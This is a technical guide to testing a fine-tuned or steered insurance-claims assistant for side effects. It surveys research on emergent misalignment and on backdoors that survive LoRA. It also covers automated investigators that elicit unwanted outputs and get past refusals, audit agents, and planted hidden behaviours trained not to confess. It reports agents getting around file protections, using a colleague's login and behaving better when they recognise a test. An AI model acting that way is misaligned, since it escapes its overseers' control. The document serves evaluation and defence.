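For the decision itself, the best starting point is a strong model that gets a detailed prompt and reasons before it writes the record. None of these benchmarks tests decisions on insurance claims, so the insurer has to compare models on past claims with known outcomes. LoRA is worth trying if the prompted model keeps making the same kind of mistake and handlers have corrected a few thousand records. The adapted open model would still have to beat the best closed model with a prompt. A steering vector is a poor fit because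 a constant push towards `decline` would also affect claims that the insurer should pay.

The insurer should also try a prompt first for tone, given the results for prompts in AxBench and SteerScope. If readers who don't know which system wrote each explanation still find too many of them harsh, the insurer should try an open model and compare LoRA with a trained vector such as PSR. The SteerScope results favour PSR when there are only a few dozen edited letters, while several hundred would be enough to test LoRA fairly. A vector would also make sense if the insurer wanted to adjust the tone from claim to claim, for instance to write more gently after a death.

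To enforce the ban on promises, the insurer needs an instruction in the prompt and rejection sampling with a promise checker. Whether that is enough depends on how many promises the checker misses on realistic claims. If it misses too many, the insurer's lawyers could approve a list of sentences, and the schema could accept only those in `explanation`. This would rule out any promise not on the list, but the letters would include less detail about each customer's case.

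## Testing for unintended changes

An adapter or steering vector that makes the insurer's explanations more neutral may also change which requests the assistant refuses, how readily it agrees with customers, or how it answers questions unrelated to insurance. Tests of tone will not detect these changes, so the insurer needs a second set of tests, which it runs on the old and new versions under identical conditions.

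### What to measure

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) assembles 18 public datasets to test what else changes when a developer steers a model. Most of these datasets work equally well for testing a new adapter or prompt. The last row of the table comes from research on fine-tuning.

| Area | Typical test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Multiple-choice questions in science and law | Fewer correct answers |
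| Refusal | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful | Answering the harmful ones or refusing the harmless ones |
| Truthfulness | Common misconceptions, and documents that lack the answer | More false or invented answers |
| Bias | Questions that invite a stereotype | More stereotyped answers |
| Manner towards users | Users who state a wrong opinion | More agreement with the user |
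| Unrelated prompts | Open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | Malicious or illegal suggestions |

The documents that lack an answer most closely resemble the insurer's work, since customers may leave out a date or a receipt. The insurer should run the whole set once with its usual system prompt and format enforcement and once without them, because a JSON mask restricts the output so much that bad answers are hard to notice.

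Training itself can also change a model's behaviour, regardless of what the examples contain. *EMERGE*, a benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), therefore compares each trained model with a second model trained on matched harmless data. It also tests ability separately, because a loss of ability can be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

### Telling a change from noise

Suppose the insurer runs the assistant on 500 past claims before and after adding a tone adapter, and checks each decision against the correct one. The assistant decides 450 claims correctly before the change and 435 after, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

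| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 425 | 25 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 40 |

If the insurer treats these as two separate samples, the 95% interval runs from a gain of one point to a loss of seven, so the fall could be luck. But both versions saw the same claims, and the 465 on which they did equally well say nothing about which is better. Only the 35 that changed matter. If the adapter had no effect on accuracy, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would then occur 1.7% of the time. This probability is called a p-value. With b claims that got worse, c that got better and n in total, the standard error of the difference is:

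√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 for separate samples, and the interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a loss of 5.3. The adapter probably made the decisions worse.

Because the assistant samples its tokens at random, some decisions will change even between two runs of the same version. This adds changes in both directions, so the coin-toss calculation still holds. The 500 prompts have to be separate claims, since ten rewordings of 50 claims would provide much less evidence. The result applies only to this adapter, and another training run on the same letters could turn out differently.

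A difference that could be due to chance does not show that nothing changed. If eight decisions had got worse and five better, the insurer could rule out a loss of more than about two points, but not a loss of one. It should decide before the test how large a loss it would accept, then require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit.

Testing many things at once produces false alarms. With 20 measures and a 5% threshold, about one will appear to change even if none has. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as real. Among 20 measures, the insurer's p-value of 1.7% would count only if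 at least six other results did too. It makes sense to name the few measures that matter most in advance, such as decisions and promises, and correct the rest as a group.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence that ordinary training can make a model less safe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows how often a reply got a 5.

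| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% with 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples added to Alpaca, still about four times its starting level. Safety weakened unevenly across categories, and fraud was among those that weakened most consistently, so an insurer has particular reason to test for it.

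These rates are weak evidence about current models. Checking the training data for harmful content is not enough, because Alpaca and Dolly would have passed that check.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they trained it on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. They named this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

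Two controls helped to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so it did not come from coding data in general. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not produce it either. That code was flawed too, so the effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about the assistant's intentions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each field they wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and trained GPT-4o three times on each version. They tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts, counting only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and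 the correct ones did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a concern for an insurer whose old letters subtly misstate policy terms.

Real letters may be less likely to cause broad misalignment than examples written by a model. When Wang and colleagues trained on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, while artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. An insurer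 that has another model write its training examples should check them more closely than its handlers' letters.

The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters before it became an assistant, and that training on bad examples strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in GPT-4o's activations that grew stronger after bad training. They narrowed 2.1 million directions to ten, and the most influential one corresponds to a toxic character. Adding that direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in four open models. Steering along a single direction made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way brought misaligned models almost back to their original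 rates of misalignment. These results are good causal evidence that such directions can control the behaviour, but other factors may also contribute.

Researchers still disagree about how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow training, but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

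That result calls for caution about quick remedies. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies:

- diluting the bad data with harmless data;
- training afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave during training so that the model is less likely to misbehave without one.

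In all three cases, models could pass the usual tests and still be broadly misaligned when the prompt contained certain cues, which were hard to predict. The insurer should therefore also ask its unrelated questions inside a typical claim file, where the context resembles the training data. It should also report each behaviour separately, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and that a low overall rate could hide a large shift in one behaviour.

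### Backdoors that survive an adapter

A backdoor is a hidden association that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. In a demonstration by Qi and colleagues, a model with a backdoor gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

An insurer that downloads an open model may not remove a backdoor by training the model on clean claims with LoRA. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. The trigger was a rare word or an ordinary sentence, and at least 95% of inputs containing it received the attacker's chosen label. They then trained each classifier on clean data for one of three tasks: two on the sentiment of reviews and one on whether a sentence is grammatical. After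 LoRA training, accuracy on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor, but the trigger still worked more than 98% of the time in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, trigger and task, and 84% of the time in the lowest.

Full fine-tuning weakened the trigger more than LoRA did on the sentiment task, where the trigger's success rate fell to between 9% and 78% in ten of the 12 combinations. On the grammar task it hardly helped, and the trigger still worked at least 98% of the time. So switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning does not reliably disable the trigger either.

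Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's failure to updates that are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that clean training overrides the trigger once the multiplier on the update, α/r, exceeds:

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × σ₁(W) / σ₁(BA)

σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, W is the original weights and BA is the update. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how much the update favours the correct label after subtracting its own response to the trigger. If σ₁(W) is 20 times σ₁(BA) and ρ_bd is half of ρ_eff, the multiplier has to exceed 10, but developers often use 2. Raising it is risky because very large values also reduced accuracy on clean inputs. A weak update that keeps the model from forgetting its existing abilities can also preserve a backdoor for the same reason.

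A modified version of LoRA randomly switches off some of the original weights during training, pushes the update away from the original directions, and strengthens it afterwards. On the sentiment task, this reduced how often the trigger worked to between 1% and 17% for BERT and RoBERTa. On the grammar task, a sentence used as the trigger still worked 60% and 75% of the time. None of these tests used a model that writes letters, so the exact rates may not carry over. The insurer's best protection is to get the weights directly from a developer it trusts.

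### Side effects of steering

Siu and colleagues steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with five methods. Their targets were fewer refusals, fewer hallucinations and less bias. They measured side effects by the size of the change on every dataset outside the target area:

side effect = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

For example, the root mean square of changes of +4, −3 and 0 points is 2.9. Squaring treats an improvement the same as a loss, so the result measures how much other scores changed, not how much harm was done.

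Reasoning scores changed by less than two points on average. The largest changes were in moral and political judgements and in behaviour towards users, such as flattery or needlessly prolonging a conversation. These changed by over ten points on Llama 3.1 8B and about five on the other two models. The worst single loss in behaviour towards users was 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. An insurer that tested only general ability would have missed nearly all of these changes. Agreement with the user deserves the closest attention, because an assistant that gives in more easily may also promise payment.

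Side effects depended heavily on steering strength. The standard setup excluded any setting that pushed the model's KL divergence from the original above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without that limit, side effects often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target cases also reduced side effects, except when the target was bias, because the filter then turned steering on too often.

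Steering vectors with no obvious connection to safety can still affect it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues applied difference-of-means vectors for nine behaviours to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 100 harmful requests. With plain requests, steering usually changed the share that succeeded by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests included simple tricks for getting around refusals, steering raised that share by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the behaviour.

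Li and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that steering left general ability virtually unchanged. On a broad knowledge test, Qwen 7B's score rose by as much as 12.3 points and Llama 7B's fell by as much as 8.5. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall. On a second test, each of the four Qwen models scored exactly the same with and without steering, so steering may have had no effect there. The 3-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models support the claim better, since their scores on the first test changed by at most 0.5, 3.2 and 1.5 points.

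### Predicting side effects in advance

Li and colleagues traced the safety changes to overlap with the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests in the model's activations. With one kind of trick, vectors that pointed away from this direction raised the success of harmful requests in five of the six models, with correlations of −0.92 or stronger. Removing the overlapping part of each vector removed only 11% to 25% of the effect on average, when it should have removed most of it. Refusal may involve several directions, or later layers may restore the removed part.

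In August, however, Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals in the expected way. They measured 67 behaviours, far more than the earlier study, on two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. For each vector that worked, they generated text at five strengths for 96 prompts, about 128,000 responses per model, and a judge model scored every response on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. The two studies used different vectors and requests, and it is unclear which difference matters, so low similarity does not justify skipping the refusal test.

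Between a third and a half of all pairs of behaviours affected each other, so a typical vector had 22 to 33 side effects. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Many had a common source, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers that accounted for about 64% of the variation.

Steering towards one behaviour often changed a second, but steering towards the second had no clear effect on the first. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both effects when they differ.

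Ong and colleagues' forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. It learns a matrix W that predicts how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and a probe rⱼ for each behaviour that estimates the judge's score from the later activations. For a steering vector v, the predicted effect on behaviour j is:

rⱼ · (Wv)

If Wv is (2, 1) and the probe for conciseness is (1, −3), their dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so the forecast is less concise text. Among the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast direction was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts were worse at predicting size, and knowing which behaviours usually react to steering was a better way to identify the largest effects. The insurer could use these forecasts to decide what to test first, but an error rate of about one in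 four is too high for them to replace the tests.

### Whether the named direction caused the effect

A vector built from neutral and harsh letters may make explanations more neutral only because it makes them shorter, or because adding any vector of that size disturbs the model. The usual check is to compare it with random vectors of the same norm. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show that this check is too easy to pass. Two vectors of equal norm can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted the strength of every vector until it caused the same KL divergence, about 0.1, on neutral prompts.

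To test for unintended changes, one study compared a steering vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes against three kinds of control on 128 questions.

| Control vectors | Matched or beat the real vector | Cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
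| Same example pairs, labels swapped at random | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so that much could have come from a push in almost any direction. The p-value for the swapped labels is (4 + 1) / (320 + 1), or 1.6%, which is above the 1% threshold the researchers had set in advance.

But swapping labels does not always produce a mismatched vector. In the earlier two-number example, the differences between neutral and harsh letters were (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 2). Swapping the labels of the first pair changes the sum from (6, 3) to (2, 1), which points in the same direction. All four controls that beat the real vector had a similarity to it above 0.80. The failure therefore shows that many similar vectors work about as well as the real one, not that the real one has no effect. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the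 controls are to the vector under test.

To check what the effect meant, the researchers wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. The vector improved the results for mistaken users in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three of the four, it also made the results worse for users who were right, which suggests that the model had simply become more inclined to disagree.

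Scores on fixed answers did not predict what the models would write, either. Qwen was the only model to succeed in that comparison, but when three people rated freely written replies, its rate of correcting mistaken users rose by only 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate rose by 17.2 points, without a clear loss for users who were right.

The insurer can build the same kind of mirrored test for tone. Half the claims should contain nothing unpleasant, and the other half should depend on a fact the customer will not want to hear, such as a missed deadline. A neutrality vector should remove the blame from the letters about the second half but keep the fact itself.

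## Searching for prompts that produce an unwanted behaviour

Tests for side effects use prompts written in advance, so they can miss failures that only certain wording triggers. But the insurer knows which promise it doesn't want the model to make, so it can search for a claim that leads the model to make it.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, called an investigator, to do this search. Given a response, the investigator writes a prompt intended to make the model under test produce it. The same investigator works for thousands of different responses, so the auditor doesn't have to start a new search for each one.

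### Training the investigator

The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the target model many ordinary prompts and record its responses.
2. Swap each pair around, and train the investigator to write the prompt when it sees the response.
3. Have the investigator write several prompts for each unwanted response, check which of them make that response more probable, and train it to prefer those.
4. Repeat step 3 with a penalty for prompts like those from earlier rounds.

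After step 2, the investigator's prompts are usually on the right subject but don't reliably produce the response. Step 3 makes them more effective, but the investigator tends to settle on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the response word for word. An insurer should know if a customer can get a promise by dictating it, but this doesn't show whether the target also makes promises to customers who never ask for one. Step 4 makes the investigator look for other ways to get the response.

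Write x for the prompt, y for the unwanted response, p for the target model's probabilities and q for the investigator's. Training tries to maximise the average of:

log p(y | x) − β₁ log q(x | y) + β₂ log p(x)

The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely. The second rewards diversity, because its average is β₁ times the entropy of the investigator's prompts, and that entropy is zero if the investigator always writes the same prompt. The third rewards fluency, because the target model gives gibberish a very low probability.

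If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator follows Bayes' rule:

q(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)

It then writes each prompt as often as that prompt would be the cause if the target model had produced both the prompt and the response. Take two letters to the insurer:

| Letter | Probability of the letter | Probability of a promise after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When will you pay for my roof?" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
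| "Repeat after me: we will pay." | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.000009 |

The ideal investigator would write the ordinary question 22 times as often as the dictated promise, although the question leads to a promise only 2% of the time. With other settings, the ideal probability is proportional to (p(y | x) × p(x)^β₂)^(1/β₁). Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1 in one of their main tests, and with those values the ideal investigator would write the dictated promise about 180 times as often as the ordinary question. The Bayesian reading helps explain what the objective does, but these settings favour prompts that produce the behaviour over prompts that people are likely to send.

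### Why the penalty is a Frank-Wolfe step

In each new round, the reward for a prompt is:

log p(y | x) − λ log q̄(x | y), with λ = β₁ − β₂

Here q̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. Suppose q̄ writes the dictated promise 95% of the time and a second letter, which lists the policy's benefits and asks what happens next, 1% of the time. The target promises payment with probability 0.9 after the dictated promise and 0.5 after the second letter. With λ at 0.5, the dictated promise scores −0.08 and the second letter scores 1.61, so the new investigator learns to write letters like the second.

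The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, maximises a curved function through a series of straight-line approximations. At each step it measures the slope at the current point, finds the point that would be best if that slope held everywhere, and moves part of the way there. For the investigator, a point is a distribution over prompts, and moving part of the way means mixing the newest investigator into the average:

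q̄_new = (1 − η) q̄_old + η q_latest

If η is 1/i in round i, every round has equal weight in the mixture.

To derive the penalty, Li and colleagues rewrite the objective as the average of log p(y | x), plus (β₁ − β₂) times the investigator's entropy, minus β₂ times its KL divergence from the target model's own distribution of prompts. Preference training already handles the divergence, so only the first two parts need approximating. Their slope for a prompt x is:

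log p(y | x) − (β₁ − β₂)(log q̄(x | y) + 1)

The "+ 1" adds the same amount for every prompt, so it doesn't change which prompt is best. Without it, the slope is exactly the penalised reward. The penalty therefore follows from the original objective, although real training only approximates each step.

### What the investigators found

Li and colleagues tested the method on a task where an answer was certain to exist. They had Llama 3.1 8B continue 4,096 passages of web text, then gave the investigator only the continuation of each. It had to find a prompt that would produce that continuation, not necessarily the original. Scores are log-probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better.

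| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Diversity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reversing the pairs | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| First round of preference training | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Second round, with the penalty | −1.41 | −1.07 | 2.58 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

Preference training raised the score but cut diversity by more than half. The combined investigator had more than three times the diversity of the first round and the highest top score, but its average score was lower. Diversity therefore helps an auditor who can try several prompts and keep the best, as auditors usually can.

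A promise of payment can take many forms, so the insurer would describe it in words instead of listing every sentence that counts as one. For such cases, Li and colleagues train one model to write responses that fit the description and a second to find prompts that elicit them. Training prompts directly against a judge's score worked much worse.

Li and colleagues tried this on 3,600 false statements based on common misconceptions. With 25 attempts per statement, the combined investigator got Llama 3.1 8B to support the false statement in 85.2% of cases. The first stage of training, reversing the pairs, was enough for 81.7%. Pooling three rounds, for 75 attempts per statement, raised the figure to 93%. They credit the different strategies, but some of the rise may come from tripling the attempts.

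One successful prompt was a plain question about how matadors provoke bulls, and the model replied that the colour of the cape plays a part. In another, the narrator had been bitten by a vampire. The model played along, and the test counted this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. Most readers would call that fiction rather than a factual error, so 85.2% probably overstates how often the model was misinformed. The same Llama model served as the judge.

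The investigators also got past the target model's refusals almost every time, but the same prompts worked far less often on models from other companies. This is a problem for an insurer with a closed model, because an investigator trained on an open model may not work on a closed one. The string method also needs the probability of a chosen response, which the leading closed models don't provide. A judge's score can replace the probability, but if no prompt produces a promise, every prompt gets the same score and training can't improve the investigator. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk by the same group, describes a reward for rare behaviours that uses samples from a separate model to give partial credit.

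### Conversations of several turns

A customer whose claim the insurer declines will often write back, and the assistant may give in only after the second or third letter. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small investigator model, Qwen3-4B, to write one or two further messages in a conversation. The investigator learns by trial and error from the target's actual replies, and a program or judge model scores the result. The method needs only the text of those replies, so it could in principle work with a closed model.

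Two changes improved the training. A penalty for repeating earlier wording stopped the investigator from sending the same message twice. Having the investigator state a strategy before writing the message raised its success rate against one model from about 40% to almost 80%.

The table gives average success against five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the first task, success meant that the target abandoned a correct answer when the user wrongly objected. In the second, it meant that the target ignored a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction.

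| Source of the messages | Abandons a correct answer | Ignores a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test set | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Prompted model, no training | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Model trained on past conversations | 10.4% | 0% |
| Trained search, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% |
| Trained search, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% |

Huang and colleagues report averages of 45% and 19% for the search, using the better version for each model. They conclude that fixed tests soon stop finding failures in newer models. The first task supports this, because the existing test set found almost nothing in four of the five models. In the second task, however, the existing test set did better than the search against the three smaller models and worse against the two largest. That task had just 20 conversations, so the result is a reason for the insurer to keep its hand-written tests alongside the search.

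A second message sometimes exposed a failure that the first had missed. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open and kept its answer when the user objected. When the user objected again and named another player, the model apologised and changed its answer. An insurer could apply similar pressure in a test, using a simulated customer who insists that a claims handler has already agreed to pay.

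The search took a few thousand queries to the target model, but it usually converged on a single pattern, here an indignant claim that the model had just contradicted itself. Training several investigators on different examples produced more patterns, some of which rarely worked.

### Agents that write and judge their own scenarios

A general-purpose model can also act as the investigator without extra training. Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. The auditor writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. For the insurer, it might be: "A customer with a leaking roof asks three times whether the repair is covered, with growing desperation." An auditor model then plays the customer and generates fake documents or tool results when the target requests them. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message.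 Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript.

Petri is meant for exploration, while Bloom is better suited to measuring a behaviour once the auditor knows it matters. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: a model analyses a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, acts them out with the target, and scores the results from 1 to 10. Bloom now runs on top of Petri and writes both the seed instructions and the scoring rubric (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*). Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool is independent of any AI developer.

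Invented scenarios can look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real customers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible messages and rewrote the seed instructions. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. The changes also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them.

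In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge compared each audit with a real transcript and mistook the audit for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so making an audit more realistic doesn't always change its result.

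Starting from a real conversation may be simpler. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor model continue them. A judge picked these continuations as the more realistic transcript 42% of the time, about the same as the original sessions (43%) and more than scenarios built from scratch (29%). An insurer has plenty of past correspondence it could use this way after removing personal details.

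Lim and Neo also tested whether an explicit ban works. When a file was protected against changes, three recent models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. A written rule against doing so stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. The insurer's instruction never to promise payment may likewise work perfectly on one model but not on another, so the search needs to be repeated when the model changes.

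### How well the judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The team had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which gave both an advantage. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which suits a test used only to detect whether the behaviour occurred.

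Lim and Neo had a person check 30 audits, ten for each of three behaviours, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person and the judge agreed on all ten audits for using a colleague's login. They also agreed on eight of the audits for getting around file protection, and the person could not decide the other two. Samples this small leave the true rate of agreement uncertain. If it were 74%, ten agreements in a row would still happen 5% of the time.

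On the third behaviour, editing files when the user had only asked a question, the person and the judge agreed in seven of ten cases. Weighted for how Lim and Neo chose the sample, the share of flagged cases that the person confirmed was only 55%. All three disagreements were about changes to comments or documents, which the person had not counted as real edits. Lim and Neo agree with the judge, because the rubric covered any edit. The insurer faces the same problem with "You should hear about your payment soon", so its lawyers should decide how to classify such cases before the search begins.

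A search amplifies the judge's mistakes, just as choosing the best of several responses does. If the promise checker wrongly flags "We will pay close attention to your photographs", an investigator that learns from the checker's scores may produce hundreds of harmless letters with similar sentences. A person should therefore read a sample of the flagged letters during training, while there is still time to correct the checker.

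### What a success rate means

A success rate depends on the number of attempts. A prompt that works 7.4% of the time will succeed at least once in 25 independent tries about 85% of the time. If every false statement in Li and colleagues' test had been that easy to elicit, 75 tries would have reached 99.7%. The actual figure of 93% suggests that some statements were much harder to elicit than others, which can't be seen from the average alone.

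The rate also depends on the scenarios. Anthropic notes that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out the behaviour, and calls that number largely arbitrary. If 30 of the insurer's 100 scenarios produce a promise, it doesn't follow that 30% of customers will receive one, because the auditor wrote the scenarios to be difficult. The rates can still help to compare two versions of the assistant if both face the same scenarios, auditor and judge.

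One confirmed promise shows that the assistant can make one. The insurer should then send the same claim a few hundred times to see how often the promise appears. It can also remove one detail at a time to see which ones matter. Anthropic did this after tests with Petri showed models reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, and found that the behaviour depended heavily on how much freedom to act the instructions gave the model. Estimating how many promises real customers will receive requires a random sample of real claims, or a method that accounts for how the search chose its prompts.

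A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since the investigator may have missed the behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues planted in a model a habit of growing steadily more enthusiastic, three auditor models scored it about six points out of ten apart from the normal version, but GPT-5 scored the two only one point apart. In some of Lim and Neo's audits, the target never came across the colleague's login. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an auditor's results can also depend on the background material it receives, and that GPT-5.6 sometimes refused to play the auditor.

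To measure how much its search would miss, the insurer can plant the fault in a copy of the assistant. It could instruct the copy to promise payment whenever a customer mentions a newborn child, then run the search without telling the investigator about the trigger. If the search doesn't find the planted promise, finding no such promise in the real assistant is very little evidence that it doesn't make one.

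## Discovering what fine-tuning has put into a model

So far the insurer has known what to search for. Suppose it buys a ready-made adapter for neutral letters, and the adapter also makes the assistant recommend one particular repair firm whenever a claim mentions water damage. Nobody at the insurer would think to test for that. But the adapter modifies a public model, so the insurer can run that model with and without the adapter and compare the results.

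### Testing auditors on planted behaviours

To find out whether an audit works, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and have an auditor look for it without knowing what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Their 14 behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour in two ways:

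- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour had appeared.

The trained models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The team therefore collected conversations in which an automated attacker had extracted a confession, and had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confession. They trained one version of each model to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other to also avoid the original confessions, and it revealed its behaviour less often. The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and trained against confession in two ways, which produced 56 models.

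The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under test, set its system prompt and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied openings that the model continues as raw text | 58.0% |
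| Varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words forced on the model's reply | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used an auxiliary model that wrote 20 or 100 inputs at a time and returned all the results. Without the auxiliary model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

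These rates don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour. If an audit gave an insurer ten guesses about a clean adapter, the insurer would have ten false leads to check. Repeating a weak audit doesn't necessarily help. Audits using ordinary chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models they found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs.

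### Why good evidence may not help

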